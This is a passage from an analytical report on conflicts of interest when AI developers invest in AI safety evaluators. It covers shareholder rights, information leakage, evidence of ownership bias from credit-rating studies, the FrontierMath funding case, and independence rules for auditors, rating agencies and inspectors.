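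A small investor can usually vote on these matters but can't block them alone. Anthropic has about 2% of Goodfire's Series A shares, so if a decision needed a majority of that series, Anthropic could stop it only if investors with about another 48% also opposed it. But an AI company that bought most of a round could have a veto while owning a small part of the startup. For example, if it bought 60% of a series that made up 10% of an evaluator's shares, it would own 6% of the evaluator and could block anything that needed a majority of the series.

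A right of first refusal can apply to founders' sales of their shares or to a sale of the whole company. The NVCA's agreement covers founders' shares, giving the company and then its investors a chance to buy them on the same terms. It does not let an investor match an offer for the whole company, though corporate investors sometimes ask for that right. A right to match discourages other bidders, who would have to spend time and money preparing an offer that the investor could match. If Anthropic had held that right over Goodfire, OpenAI might have had less reason to explore a purchase, and Anthropic would have been entitled to learn the terms of a serious offer.

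| Right | What the investor gets | Would an investor with under 1% normally have it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Share breakdown** | Enough information to calculate its percentage | Yes |
| **Accounts and budget** | Revenue, costs and spending plans | Probably not |
| **Inspection** | Visits, company books and talks with officers | Probably not |
| **Delaware records request** | Formal records, for a proper purpose | Yes by law, but the NVCA agreement waives it |
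| **Board seat** | Board papers and a vote on the board | No |
| **Board observer** | Board papers and attendance | No, unless it negotiates one |
| **Pro rata right** | A chance to keep its percentage | Probably not |
| **Consent rights** | A vote with other preferred shareholders | It has a vote, but rarely a veto |
| **First refusal on founders' shares** | A chance to match an outside buyer's terms | Sometimes |
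| **First refusal on the whole company** | A chance to match a takeover offer | No |

On these standard terms, Anthropic would learn little from its Goodfire shares and could not block anything on its own. But Goodfire and Menlo announced the investment without saying what rights came with it. A startup may give an AI company better terms than the size of its stake would normally earn, because the startup values the company's name or hopes for its cooperation. The startup can put those terms in a side letter, a separate contract with one investor, which outsiders would not see.

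### What an evaluator's papers could reveal

Financial accounts contain few scientific secrets. An income statement shows total revenue and broad types of cost, but usually does not name customers. It would not include test questions, a model's answers or its weights.

But an evaluator may have so few customers that its totals reveal details about individual ones. Suppose an AI company pays an evaluator $2 million a quarter and, as an investor, sees that total revenue was $5 million. If the evaluator's only other large customer is a rival, the AI company knows that the rival paid about $3 million. Monthly accounts would also show when the work began, which could hint at when the rival plans to release a model.

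A budget can reveal what the evaluator will test next. If the budget includes money for biologists and laboratory time in March, the investor might guess that a test of biological risks is coming. The investor could then prepare its own model for that kind of test, which would make a good result less informative.

Board papers could reveal much more:

- **Customers:** which developers are about to sign, renew or cancel contracts, and at what price
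- **Planned tests:** which models the evaluator hopes to examine, and which dangers it will look for
- **Unreleased results:** a warning to directors that a critical report is coming, perhaps with lawyers' advice about it
- **A rival's weaknesses:** a summary of a failed safeguard, or of a problem that may delay a release

An evaluator's unreleased results are sensitive even when they concern the investor's own model. Developers often get to check a report for confidential information before publication, but one that has invested in the evaluator might learn of the findings earlier, while the evaluator is still deciding what to conclude. The investor would then have more time to press for changes.

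Board papers would rarely contain raw test results or instructions for defeating a safeguard, because directors don't normally need them. But even a single sentence could help a competitor. If directors learned that a rival's model had failed a cybersecurity test and would be two months late, an AI company with a seat on the board could use that information to plan its own launch.

### Why the standard competitor clause may not help

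The NVCA template lets a startup deny financial statements, inspections and observer rights to a "Competitor". The definition covers anyone else in the startup's line of business, which the startup has to describe. If an evaluator described its business as "testing the safety of AI models", OpenAI could argue that it is not a competitor because it builds AI models and does not sell safety tests.

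An AI company that invests in an evaluator competes mainly with the evaluator's customers. To protect those customers, a clause would have to cover any company that develops frontier models and anyone acting for it. Otherwise, an evaluator could follow the template exactly and still send its budget to a developer whose rivals it tests.

The definition also exempts most financial investors. A venture firm does not count as a competitor just because it invests in one, as long as it owns less than 20% of that company and cannot choose any of its directors. Menlo's $14 billion stake in Anthropic was about 1.5% of the company in June 2026. If Goodfire had named Anthropic as a competitor, Menlo would still have kept its own information rights, provided it could not choose an Anthropic director.

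Confidentiality clauses leave another gap. Under the NVCA agreement, investors can use confidential information only to monitor or make decisions about their investment, but they can share it with their own partners and shareholders in the ordinary course of business if they tell the recipients to keep it confidential. Under these terms, the OpenAI Startup Fund could pass an evaluator's accounts to Microsoft, an outside partner in the fund that also develops AI models. The drafting notes suggest that a startup consider banning disclosure to competitors, but the startup would again need to define "competitor" in a way that covered Microsoft.

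### Redaction, recusal and fewer rights

When an evaluator's board discusses an investor or its rivals, it can remove the relevant pages from that investor's copy of the board papers and ask the investor's representative to leave the room. This only works if someone other than the investor decides what to remove before the papers go out, because a director who reads about a rival's failed test still knows about it even if they don't vote.

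Altman has relied on recusal in a different kind of conflict. The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reported on a list of his investments in businesses that had dealt with OpenAI. He told the court in Elon Musk's lawsuit that he had recused himself from key discussions with companies he had invested in. A congressional committee had asked him the week before for information on OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies. Recusal could prevent him from negotiating for both sides, but he would still know a great deal about OpenAI's plans when managing his investments.

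A simpler option is not to give the investor these rights. NVCA (2020) offers wording for this in a model letter about investments subject to US national security review. Under its terms, the investor gets no control of the company, no board seat or observer, and no access to important non-public technical information. An evaluator could adapt the letter for an AI company and add its own customers' names, test plans and unpublished findings to the information the investor cannot access.

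An investor without access to a startup's internal documents could still value its shares from the prices that others pay in later funding rounds. It would have more trouble spotting bad management before the startup ran out of money, so it might offer less for the shares. An investor as rich as Anthropic could easily bear that risk.

### How OpenAI limits its investors' access

OpenAI and Anthropic have faced the same problem from the other side, because some of their own investors also back or run competitors.

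Clark's *Will OpenAI's Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?* reported that OpenAI had asked investors in its $6.6 billion funding round of 2024 to stop backing certain rivals, including Anthropic and Musk's xAI. According to TechCrunch, Altman later denied under oath in Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI had imposed a general ban on backing rivals. He said that investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made "non-passive investments" in its competitors.

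A passive investor usually has no board seat and no part in running the company. Under the rule as Altman described it, a venture firm could therefore own a small stake in Anthropic and keep reading OpenAI's confidential papers. If it took a seat on Anthropic's board, it could keep its OpenAI shares but would lose access to those papers.

Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reported that Altimeter was expected to join Sequoia in backing both companies. With so many shared investors, a ban on owning rivals' shares would shut out a lot of money, so limiting investors' access to information is more practical.

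An evaluator could use a stricter version of OpenAI's rule. A venture firm might start with no conflict and acquire one later, so it makes sense to cut off its access at that point. But a frontier AI company that buys shares in an evaluator already competes with the evaluator's other customers, so it should have no access from the first day.

### Do non-voting shares and ownership caps work?

Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic and also sell their own AI models. After Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Both stakes consist entirely of non-voting Class N shares, and Anthropic's co-founders keep control through a special share.

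Earlier court disclosures indicated that Google had no board seat or observer at Anthropic either, according to the investment platform Allocations. The lack of a seat or observer matters because non-voting shares alone do not keep information from an investor. The NVCA agreement bases its threshold for information rights on how many shares an investor owns, not how many votes it has. An AI company could therefore accept non-voting shares in an evaluator and still receive the evaluator's budget.

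A contract also limits Google's stake in Anthropic to 15%, according to court documents cited in Nolan (2026), *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*. Google agreed to buy another $10 billion of shares alongside the listing. If that purchase would put Google over an ownership threshold, it would buy fewer shares and provide the rest of the money through a note, a form of debt, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*. The threshold does not limit how much Google can lend Anthropic.

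Amazon also holds notes that can convert into Anthropic shares, but only while its stake stays at or below 12%. Amazon can waive this limit itself, though it chose not to for the listing. Converting all the notes would raise its stake to 23.6%. An evaluator that wanted a cap to reassure its other customers would need one that the investor could not lift alone and that counted loans and notes as well as shares.

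Amazon and Google also have influence over Anthropic through their business with it. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon over periods of seven to ten years. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these arrangements give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", and that those companies may learn things that help their competing products.

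An evaluator could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If it ran its tests on Google's cloud, used Anthropic's Claude to write code and sold most of its services to OpenAI, each company might learn something about the evaluator's work without owning a share. The evaluator would need to check the data terms in its supplier and customer contracts as carefully as those in its investment agreements.

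Much of this is public only because Anthropic listed its shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes 33 documents that Anthropic filed with its registration statement, including an investors' rights agreement and financing contracts with Amazon, Google and the chipmaker Broadcom. But Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, such as the revenue targets that Google's funding depends on.

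### What the FTC found about access to secrets

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has examined what large investors can learn from AI companies. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Anthropic to provide documents about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reported the staff's findings.

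The staff found that the partnerships gave the cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information that others might not have. This included details of AI models and how the developers built them, confidential chip plans, the developers' finances, and figures on customers' usage and revenue. The cloud companies might be able to use this information to develop products that competed with their partners'.

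The partnerships might allow each company to place engineers at the other, where they could learn about its technology. Some agreements also gave the investor a right to be consulted or potential influence through a board seat.

The report does not establish that any investor misused what it learned, and the staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They grouped or anonymised details to protect the companies' secrets, and some terms applied to only one or two of the three partnerships, so a reader often cannot tell which investor had which right. The evidence stops in September 2024, apart from some later public information.

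These were multibillion-dollar partnerships, and an AI company that put $1 million into an evaluator could not expect nearly as much access. But the shares were only part of each deal, and investors also learned about the developers by renting computers to them, designing chips with them and selling their models.

The report has not settled what regulators should do about such access. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) called the report's significance uncertain under the Trump administration. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it began the study, was still warning about conflicts of interest when Anthropic listed its shares, according to Lichtenberg.

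### Do startups fear their corporate investors?

Startups in other industries have long worried that a corporate investor will copy their ideas. Gary Dushnitsky and Myles Shaver (2009), in *Limitations to Interorganizational Knowledge Acquisition*, studied 1,646 startups that received venture funding in the 1990s. They noted that a corporation will not invest in an invention until it understands it, but once the inventor explains it, the corporation may copy it.

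In a comparison of industries, corporations were less likely to invest in startups in their own industry where patents and similar rights protected inventions poorly, and more likely to do so where protection was strong. This pattern fits the idea that startups avoid investors who could easily copy them.

An evaluator is more like the weakly protected startups. It can patent some of its tools, but not a finding that a rival's model fails a certain test. Its private test questions also lose much of their value once a developer has seen them. Evaluators with the most sensitive information may therefore refuse AI companies' money, and those that accept it may have less to lose or better protection.

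In *Swimming with Sharks* (2008), Riitta Katila, Jeff Rosenberger and Kathleen Eisenhardt studied 25 years of corporate investments in five US technology industries to learn why some startups take the risk anyway. Startups were more likely to accept a potentially dangerous investor when they needed something established companies were especially able to provide, such as manufacturing or large amounts of money. They were also more likely to do so when they could protect themselves through secrecy or timing, for instance by waiting until their technology was further developed.

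A frontier AI company can offer a safety startup access to a closed model's internals, which an ordinary venture firm cannot. That access could make the company's investment attractive even to founders who worry about leaks. But it also makes secrets harder to keep, because an interpretability startup may have to show the company how its methods work in order to use them on the company's model.

Both studies examine which investments took place, so they are better evidence of startups' fears than of how often corporate investors steal ideas. They also concern startups protecting their own inventions, while an evaluator holds its customers' secrets, which a founder who badly needs money may be too willing to risk. OpenAI can refuse to let an evaluator see its unreleased models if it dislikes the evaluator's investors, but it has to know who they are and what evaluator information they can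 read.

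## Does owning part of an examiner change its verdicts?

An AI company that owns part of an evaluator may never need to ask for a more favorable report, because the evaluator's managers can guess that it would prefer one. Bias could arise in several ways, and each would leave different evidence.

### How a verdict could bend

An evaluator that plans to raise money soon has a reason to keep its investor happy, since losing that investor's support could lower the value of its founders' and employees' shares. It might therefore write milder reports on the investor's models. If so, those reports would be milder in the months before a funding round than in the months after it.

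Founders who hope to sell the whole company have more money at stake, and the likely buyer may not be their current investor, as when OpenAI considered buying Goodfire. Any leniency toward a prospective buyer would start when takeover talks began and fade if they failed. Outsiders often hear about such talks late, so they might notice the pattern only years afterwards.

Evaluators also need access to the developer's models, and often help from its engineers. This access helps them do better work, but it also benefits the developer, because evaluators would rather not lose it. Favourable reports from evaluators with deep access are hard to interpret, because they might reflect either bias or better information. It would be stronger evidence of bias if a developer cut an evaluator's access after a critical report and the evaluator's next report was milder.

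The easiest way for an evaluator to help an investor may be to choose tests that the investor's model will pass, because then the evaluator doesn't have to publish anything false. Suppose a model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons but obeys malicious instructions hidden in web pages. An evaluator that tests only the refusals can publish accurate results that make the model look safe. Evidence of this favoritism would be a topic that the evaluator tests in other developers' models but not in its investor's.

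A damaging finding costs the developer fewer sales if it comes out a month after the model goes on sale, or if the summary calls a serious flaw an "area for improvement". The evaluator also avoids a quarrel with the developer. Dated test records and early drafts would reveal the delay or the softened wording, but outsiders seldom see them.

The evaluator could also be harsher on the investor's rivals. The investor might then win customers from them, and the evaluator might even gain a reputation for toughness. On a leaderboard, taking two points from every rival produces the same order as giving the investor's model two extra points. A reader could tell which had happened only by comparing the scores with those that an evaluator with no ties to the investor gave the same models.

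### When would an evaluator publish bad news?

Suppose an evaluator finds a serious flaw in its investor's newest model. For simplicity, suppose also that the evaluator's managers care only about money. All the figures in this example are invented.

The evaluator hopes the investor will put $10 million into its next funding round. Losing that cheque would not cost it $10 million, because it could sell the same shares to someone else, but the delay and a lower price might cost it $4 million. Publishing the flaw raises the chance of losing the cheque by 30 percentage points. If the evaluator hides the flaw, there is a 10% chance that its other clients find out and leave, which would cost it $15 million in future profit. The expected costs are:

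publish: 0.30 × $4 million = $1.2 million

hide: 0.10 × $15 million = $1.5 million

Publishing is cheaper, but only by $0.3 million. A change in any one of the four numbers could reverse the choice:

| Assumption | Starting value | Hiding becomes cheaper if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of losing the investor's cheque | $4 million | above $5 million |
| Added chance of losing the cheque | 30 points | above 37.5 points |
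| Cost of losing other clients | $15 million | below $12 million |
| Chance that other clients find out | 10% | below 8% |

The chance that someone discovers a hidden flaw depends heavily on who else can test the model. If no other evaluator has the necessary access, the chance might be 2%, and hiding the flaw would cost $0.3 million on average. If a second evaluator is running similar tests, the chance might be 40%, and the average cost would be $6 million.

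An investor has less influence over an evaluator that could easily replace its money. If losing the investor would cost the evaluator only $1 million, the evaluator would lose less by publishing an unfavourable result than by withholding it, even if the investor was certain to leave. A small investor, such as Anthropic in Goodfire, therefore has little leverage unless it might invest much more later.

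The evaluator could also publish the flaw in softer language. Suppose this raises the chance of losing the cheque by only 10 percentage points, and there is a 2% chance that other clients notice and leave. The expected cost is then $0.4 million plus $0.3 million, or $0.7 million, less than that of either publishing in full or hiding the flaw. Softened findings are therefore probably a bigger concern for readers than suppressed ones.

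Clients may not punish leniency. Companies that issue securities backed by commercial mortgages usually choose and pay the agency that rates those securities, and they want high ratings. Baghai and Becker found in *Reputations and Credit Ratings* that after a procedural mistake shut Standard & Poor's (S&P) out of much of this business, S&P eased its standards compared with other agencies and won some of the business back. An evaluator whose other clients are AI developers could be similarly tempted to be lenient. The fear of losing clients is a better safeguard if those clients are insurers or governments, which would suffer from a misleading report.

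### Moody's and the companies its owners held

The closest direct evidence on ownership comes from credit ratings, which are opinions about how likely a borrower is to repay. The rating agency Moody's uses a scale from Aaa down to C, in steps called notches. It became a separate listed company in October 2000. Over the following decade, its two largest shareholders were Warren Buffett's investment company, Berkshire Hathaway, and the fund manager Davis Selected Advisors, with average stakes of 16.4% and 6.9%.

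Both also owned shares in companies whose bonds Moody's rated, much as Menlo Ventures owns shares in Goodfire and Anthropic. *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017) investigated whether those companies got better ratings.

Companies that Buffett picks may deserve good ratings, so a high rating alone proves nothing. The researchers therefore compared Moody's rating of each bond with S&P's rating of the same bond, since a company's real strengths should impress both agencies. They turned the ratings into numbers, with lower numbers for better ratings, and calculated:

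gap = S&P's rating − Moody's rating

A positive gap means that Moody's rated the bond more favorably. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (2015), a working paper, covers 9,550 new bonds that 972 companies issued from 2001 to 2010. A bond counted as linked if its issuer had made up at least 0.25% of Berkshire's or Davis's portfolio in each of the previous four quarters and that shareholder had owned at least 5% of Moody's for three years. There were 927 linked bonds.

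After the researchers allowed for differences between the companies and between the bonds, Moody's ratings were 0.467 notches more favourable to linked bonds, equivalent to raising nearly half of them by one notch. The working paper also estimates that a bond rated one notch better by Moody's paid about 0.26 percentage points less interest. For an average bond of $325 million, the more favourable rating saved the issuer about $400,000 a year in interest.

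A shareholder with 10% of that company would gain only $40,000 of this, a trivial sum to Berkshire. So if ownership caused the favour, it did so without a large payoff on each bond. That weakens any argument that a stake is too small to make bias worthwhile for the investor, because an evaluator's staff may try to please an important owner without working out what the owner gains.

Moody's favoured companies more when their ownership ties to it were stronger. The favour averaged 0.73 notches in the tenth of cases where Berkshire and Davis owned the largest shares of the issuer. It was 0.588 notches for companies in Berkshire's portfolio and 0.45 for those in Davis's, which is consistent with Berkshire's larger stake in Moody's. There was no significant benefit for companies whose shareholders had held 5% of Moody's only briefly.

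Moody's was also slower to downgrade linked companies. Kedia and colleagues found 398 cases in which Moody's and S&P made the same downgrade within a year of each other. For linked companies, Moody's was about 71 days slower relative to S&P. They found no significant difference in the timing of upgrades, but only five of the upgrades involved linked companies.

### Could something else explain the gap?

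S&P rated linked bonds no more harshly than other bonds. Moody's also rated them more favorably than Fitch, the third-largest agency, did.

Another possibility is that Berkshire, Davis and Moody's all recognised the same well-run companies. To test this, the researchers looked at companies that had been important holdings of Berkshire or Davis both before and after Moody's listed its shares. Moody's favoured these companies only after the listing. An earlier study, *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2014), found that Moody's rated issuers in general more favourably after it listed. The before-and-after comparison could pick up that wider change, but the main result comes from comparing linked companies with others rated in the same period.

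The researchers did not find that Moody's higher ratings went to companies with a lower estimated risk of default, or that its rating changes moved the price of insurance against default more than usual. Both would be expected if Moody's knew more about linked companies through its shareholders.

However, the evidence against the better-information explanation is fairly weak. Only about 4% of the Moody's rating changes in the insurance-price test, or roughly 34, involved linked companies. The most direct check would be whether highly rated linked companies defaulted more often than their ratings implied, but none of the linked bonds defaulted within two years of issue.

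The study also covers only two stable owners of one agency. The researchers looked for the same pattern at S&P, but its parent company, McGraw-Hill, had only one comparable shareholder, Goldman Sachs, for just three quarters. The working paper called the evidence of favourable treatment by S&P significant, while the published article calls it "weak".

### Did the owners have to ask?

Nobody has shown that Berkshire or Davis asked for a better rating. Buffett told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he was not "in position to evaluate the internal controls" at Moody's, according to Fortune's *Buffett still smarting from downgrade* (2010). Moody's told the Financial Times that ownership of its shares had "absolutely no bearing on our ratings actions" and that it kept its analysts separate from its commercial side.

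In April 2009 Moody's cut Berkshire's own rating by two notches, from Aaa to Aa2 (McIntyre, 2009, *Buffett & Berkshire*), so owning the largest stake in Moody's did not guarantee Berkshire a top rating. But anyone who suspected favouritism would have checked that rating first, and a slightly generous rating for a company Berkshire held would have been much harder to notice. Similarly, a part-owned evaluator could be scrupulous when evaluating its investor's flagship model and more generous in work that gets less attention.

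Promotion decisions can also bias an examiner's staff. *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies* (Kisgen, Nickerson and colleagues, 2018) found that accurate analysts at Moody's were more likely to be promoted, but those who downgraded companies more often were less likely to be. An analyst could learn from colleagues' careers that harsh ratings were unwelcome without ever hearing from a shareholder. The study concerns pressure to please the companies that pay for ratings, but staff could learn to please an owner in the same way.

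Berkshire's and Davis's large holdings in Moody's were public knowledge, but bond buyers do not seem to have taken them into account. Kedia and colleagues found that companies linked to these shareholders saved as much interest from a higher Moody's rating as other companies did. Disclosing that a developer owns part of an evaluator may therefore do little good unless readers know how much to discount the evaluator's reports.

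### What later studies found

Jiang (2019) argued in *Semiparametric Estimation of a Credit Rating Model* that the Moody's study may overstate the effect of Berkshire, Moody's largest owner. About 90% of the bonds that Moody's rated between 2001 and 2016 came from companies in which at least one Moody's shareholder had invested. If Berkshire and Goldman Sachs, another shareholder, both owned part of a company, researchers could attribute a favourable rating to Berkshire's stake when it was due to Goldman Sachs's. Ownership would still be affecting the rating in that case.

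Jiang (2021) tracked more than 1,500 Moody's shareholders to avoid this problem. Jiang also found that companies linked to these shareholders were more likely to get better ratings, mainly when their bonds were fairly safe, and suggests this is because overrating a risky bond is more dangerous for the agency's reputation. However, Jiang's model predicts Moody's ratings from information about each company and bond and does not compare them with another agency's, so real strengths that the model left out could look like favouritism.

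*Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, a preprint, uses a different method, comparing companies linked to Berkshire with a weighted mix of other companies chosen to resemble them before the listing. The estimated bias in their favour reached nearly two notches in 2005 and then gradually shrank. Berkshire owned at least 12% of Moody's until the end of 2010, so its ownership alone cannot explain the decline. The studies find bias in the same direction, but their estimates of its size differ.

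Researchers have found a similar pattern in ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* (Tang, Yan and Yao, 2025) studied the rating agency KLD and companies that shared a large shareholder with it. When a change in KLD's ownership created such a link, KLD later raised the company's rating, but other agencies did not. Companies with high initial ratings and a shared owner also tended to perform worse later, which is hard to explain if KLD rated them higher because it knew more about them.

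The shared owners seemed to pass on some favourable information, though mostly about minor matters. The effect was stronger when the owner held a larger share of the agency. Tang and colleagues warned that they had studied only one agency over a fairly short period, and did not claim to have established how the influence worked.

After Moody's and S&P bought ESG rating agencies, those agencies gave higher ESG ratings to companies that already paid their new owner for credit ratings, according to a 2024 research brief from the Kellogg School of Management. The increase was about 17% of the standard deviation of other agencies' ratings. An AI company that owned a whole evaluator might similarly want good results for its biggest customers' products as well as its own models.

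Ordinary business ties can have effects of a similar size. Rating agencies in India rated companies about 0.3 notches higher when those companies also bought other services from them, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*. The effect in the Moody's study was 0.467 notches, though the countries and methods differ. An evaluator that refuses a developer's investment but depends on its contracts may still have much of the same conflict of interest.

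### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

The closest case in AI did not involve owning shares. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, original maths problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it said had solved about 25% of the problems. In a new version of its paper released the same day, Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for its support.

The following month, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Most had believed only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

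Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finishing. Epoch AI could test any developer's models and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

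Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu wrote in reply to the LessWrong post that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Commenters pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on them. A developer that can run a test whenever it likes can try many versions of a model and keep the methods that produce the best scores. OpenAI's rivals could not do this with FrontierMath.

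The 50 held-back solutions were supposed to allow an independent check. The economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still own and see the problems. He also criticised Epoch AI's staff, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, for giving a muddled account of whether the set already existed. Besiroglu had replied as if it did, while Epoch AI's lead mathematician said the team was still developing it. The objection about access is serious because a company that has the problems can pay mathematicians to solve them, so holding back the solutions makes cheating slower and more expensive but not impossible.

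Epoch AI called its lack of openness a mistake. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they started work, and to publish those terms. The benchmark's current page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, states that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Epoch AI has also created a benchmark of unsolved maths problems whose solutions a computer can check, described in *About FrontierMath*. Because nobody knows the answers to these problems, no developer can get them early.

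In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the original FrontierMath problems because of errors. Nothing suggests that these errors favoured OpenAI, but it had been hard for outsiders to find the errors because the problems were secret.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI's funding changed a published Epoch AI score. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first in maths but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. The software engineering result is only weak evidence of fairness, because any advantage from FrontierMath would show up in maths, where OpenAI's model came first.

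Everything OpenAI gained from FrontierMath came through a contract. Epoch AI could have refused all investment and still given one developer early access to the test and control over when the public learned of the arrangement. FrontierMath is therefore evidence about the dangers of funding and access, but not about whether a shareholder would get more favorable verdicts.

### How to measure ownership bias in AI

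No published study appears to have measured whether an AI company's stake in an evaluator changes the evaluator's results. Researchers could adapt the method of the Moody's study by comparing a part-owned evaluator with an unconnected one that tests the same models for the same abilities:

bias = (part-owned score − unconnected score) for the investor's models − (part-owned score − unconnected score) for rivals' models

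Suppose the part-owned evaluator gives the investor's models an average of 80 points and the unconnected one gives them 74. For rivals' models, the averages are 70 and 68. The part-owned evaluator therefore scores its investor's models 6 points higher than the unconnected one does, but rivals' models only 2 points higher, a gap of 4 points in the investor's favour. Its tests might just happen to suit the investor's models, so researchers would repeat the calculation with models tested before the investment. If the gap was already 3 points then, the investment could explain only about 1 point of it.

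The main difficulty is the small number of models. If the gap between the two evaluators' scores typically varies by 4 points from model to model for reasons unrelated to ownership, reliably detecting a 2-point bias would take roughly 30 of the investor's models, even with plenty of rivals' models for comparison. Kedia and colleagues, by contrast, had 927 linked bonds. Researchers could get more data by combining several evaluators and investors. They could start with Scale AI's leaderboards, because Meta bought its stake on a known date and unconnected firms also test Meta's models.

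Scores would not show whether an evaluator skipped tests or published findings late. To make this easier to detect, evaluators could file a list of planned tests with an outside organization before they begin, then record when they confirmed each serious flaw and when they published it. If an evaluator took 90 days to publish flaws in its investor's models but 20 days to publish similar flaws in rivals' models, it would have to explain the difference.

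## Would these stakes be allowed under existing independence rules?

Accounting, credit rating and product inspection all have written rules on who may own an examiner. Under the strictest, even Anthropic's estimated 0.44% stake in Goodfire would disqualify Goodfire from judging Claude. Rules for AI evaluators are newer and mostly voluntary. Several cover an evaluator's shares in a developer but not a developer's shares in an evaluator.

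### Auditors: no stake at all

The SEC's Rule 2-01 sets out when an accounting firm is independent enough to audit a US public company. An auditor is not independent if the company it audits has, or has agreed to acquire, "any direct investment in the accounting firm". The rule has no minimum, so even a 0.5% stake disqualifies the auditor. It covers notes and options as well as shares. It would probably also cover a SAFE, which promises shares later, because it includes agreements to acquire an investment.

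The rule is looser for the audited company's officers and directors, who can own up to 5% of the accounting firm's shares before the specific ban applies. US securities law generally counts people as owners if they can vote or sell shares, even if someone else gets the profit. Sam Altman would therefore probably have counted as an owner of the shares held by the OpenAI Startup Fund while he controlled it. If the fund had owned 6% of an accounting firm, that firm could not have audited OpenAI, even though OpenAI had no money in the fund.

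Accounting rules also ban the reverse arrangement, in which an auditor has a stake in its client. Under the PCAOB's *ET Section 100*, an auditor loses its independence if the relevant staff have "any direct or material indirect financial interest in the client".

A venture firm with shares in both companies is harder to classify. The SEC treats some affiliates of an audited company as if they were the company. These can include an investor with significant influence over it. US accounting rules presume such influence when an investor holds at least 20% of the votes. Menlo Ventures owned about 1.5% of Anthropic in June 2026, so the ban on client investments would probably not cover Menlo's shares in Goodfire.

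Even if an auditor passes the specific tests, the SEC still asks whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would consider the auditor "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment". Menlo's seat on Goodfire's board could matter under that broader test.

Audit firms can operate under a complete ban on investment from clients because the accountants who work there have traditionally owned them. An evaluation startup that needs $50 million for staff and computing power usually cannot raise it from its employees. It could still raise money from other investors under a complete ban on developers' money, but many large venture firms already own shares in an AI company.

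### Rating agencies: limits at 5% and 10%

Anyone can buy shares in Moody's on the stock market, so a rule for rating agencies has to account for owners the agency did not choose. The EU's regulation on credit rating agencies, adopted in 2009 and tightened in 2013, uses ownership thresholds.

If a company owns 10% or more of "either the capital or the voting rights" of a credit rating agency, the agency cannot issue a new rating of that company and must immediately disclose that the stake could affect any rating it has already published. Anthropic's stake in Goodfire would be far under this limit, but Meta's 49% of Scale AI would be far over it, even though Meta's shares carry no votes, because the limit applies to capital as well as votes.

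The regulation also covers shared investors:

- **10% of both:** if a shareholder owns at least 10% of the agency and 10% of the rated company, the agency cannot issue a new rating of that company.
- **5% of both:** the agency can rate the company but must disclose the tie.

There is an exception for holdings through diversified funds, such as pension funds, that give the shareholder no significant influence.

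Menlo owns perhaps 11% of Goodfire, but its 1.5% stake in Anthropic is below both limits. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, the 5% disclosure rule would have applied only to a stake worth about $48 billion or more.

A weakness in the rule is that it measures a stake as a percentage of the rated company, when an owner's bias depends on how much the company matters to the owner. The Moody's study instead measured the stake as a share of the owner's portfolio, with a threshold of 0.25%. Menlo's $14 billion stake in Anthropic would far exceed that threshold, because $14 billion is 0.25% of $5.6 trillion, which is much more than a venture firm holds.

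The EU also bars anyone who owns at least 5% of one rating agency from owning 5% or more of another. A similar limit in AI would prevent one developer from buying into several evaluators. Such investments could leave the developer's rivals with few evaluators they were willing to give access.

### Inspectors: can the owner influence the result?

ISO/IEC 17020 is an international standard for organisations that inspect things such as lifts and pressure vessels. Its 2012 edition divides these inspectors into three types. Type A inspectors are independent of everyone involved. Type B inspectors work only for the organisation they belong to. Type C inspectors belong to an organisation that makes or uses such equipment, but may also inspect for outsiders, with internal safeguards.

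A type A inspector cannot share owners with a company that makes the items it inspects, unless the owners have "no ability to influence the outcome of an inspection". The standard sets no ownership threshold. An AI company that owns 0.5% of an evaluator, with no access to its documents and no vote on its board, could probably meet this condition. Meta would have difficulty meeting it with its stake in Scale, because Alexandr Wang runs Meta's AI work and chairs Scale.

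A similar condition applies to board members appointed by a shared owner. To get the equivalent of type A status for reviewing Claude, Goodfire would have to show that Menlo's director had no influence over the results.

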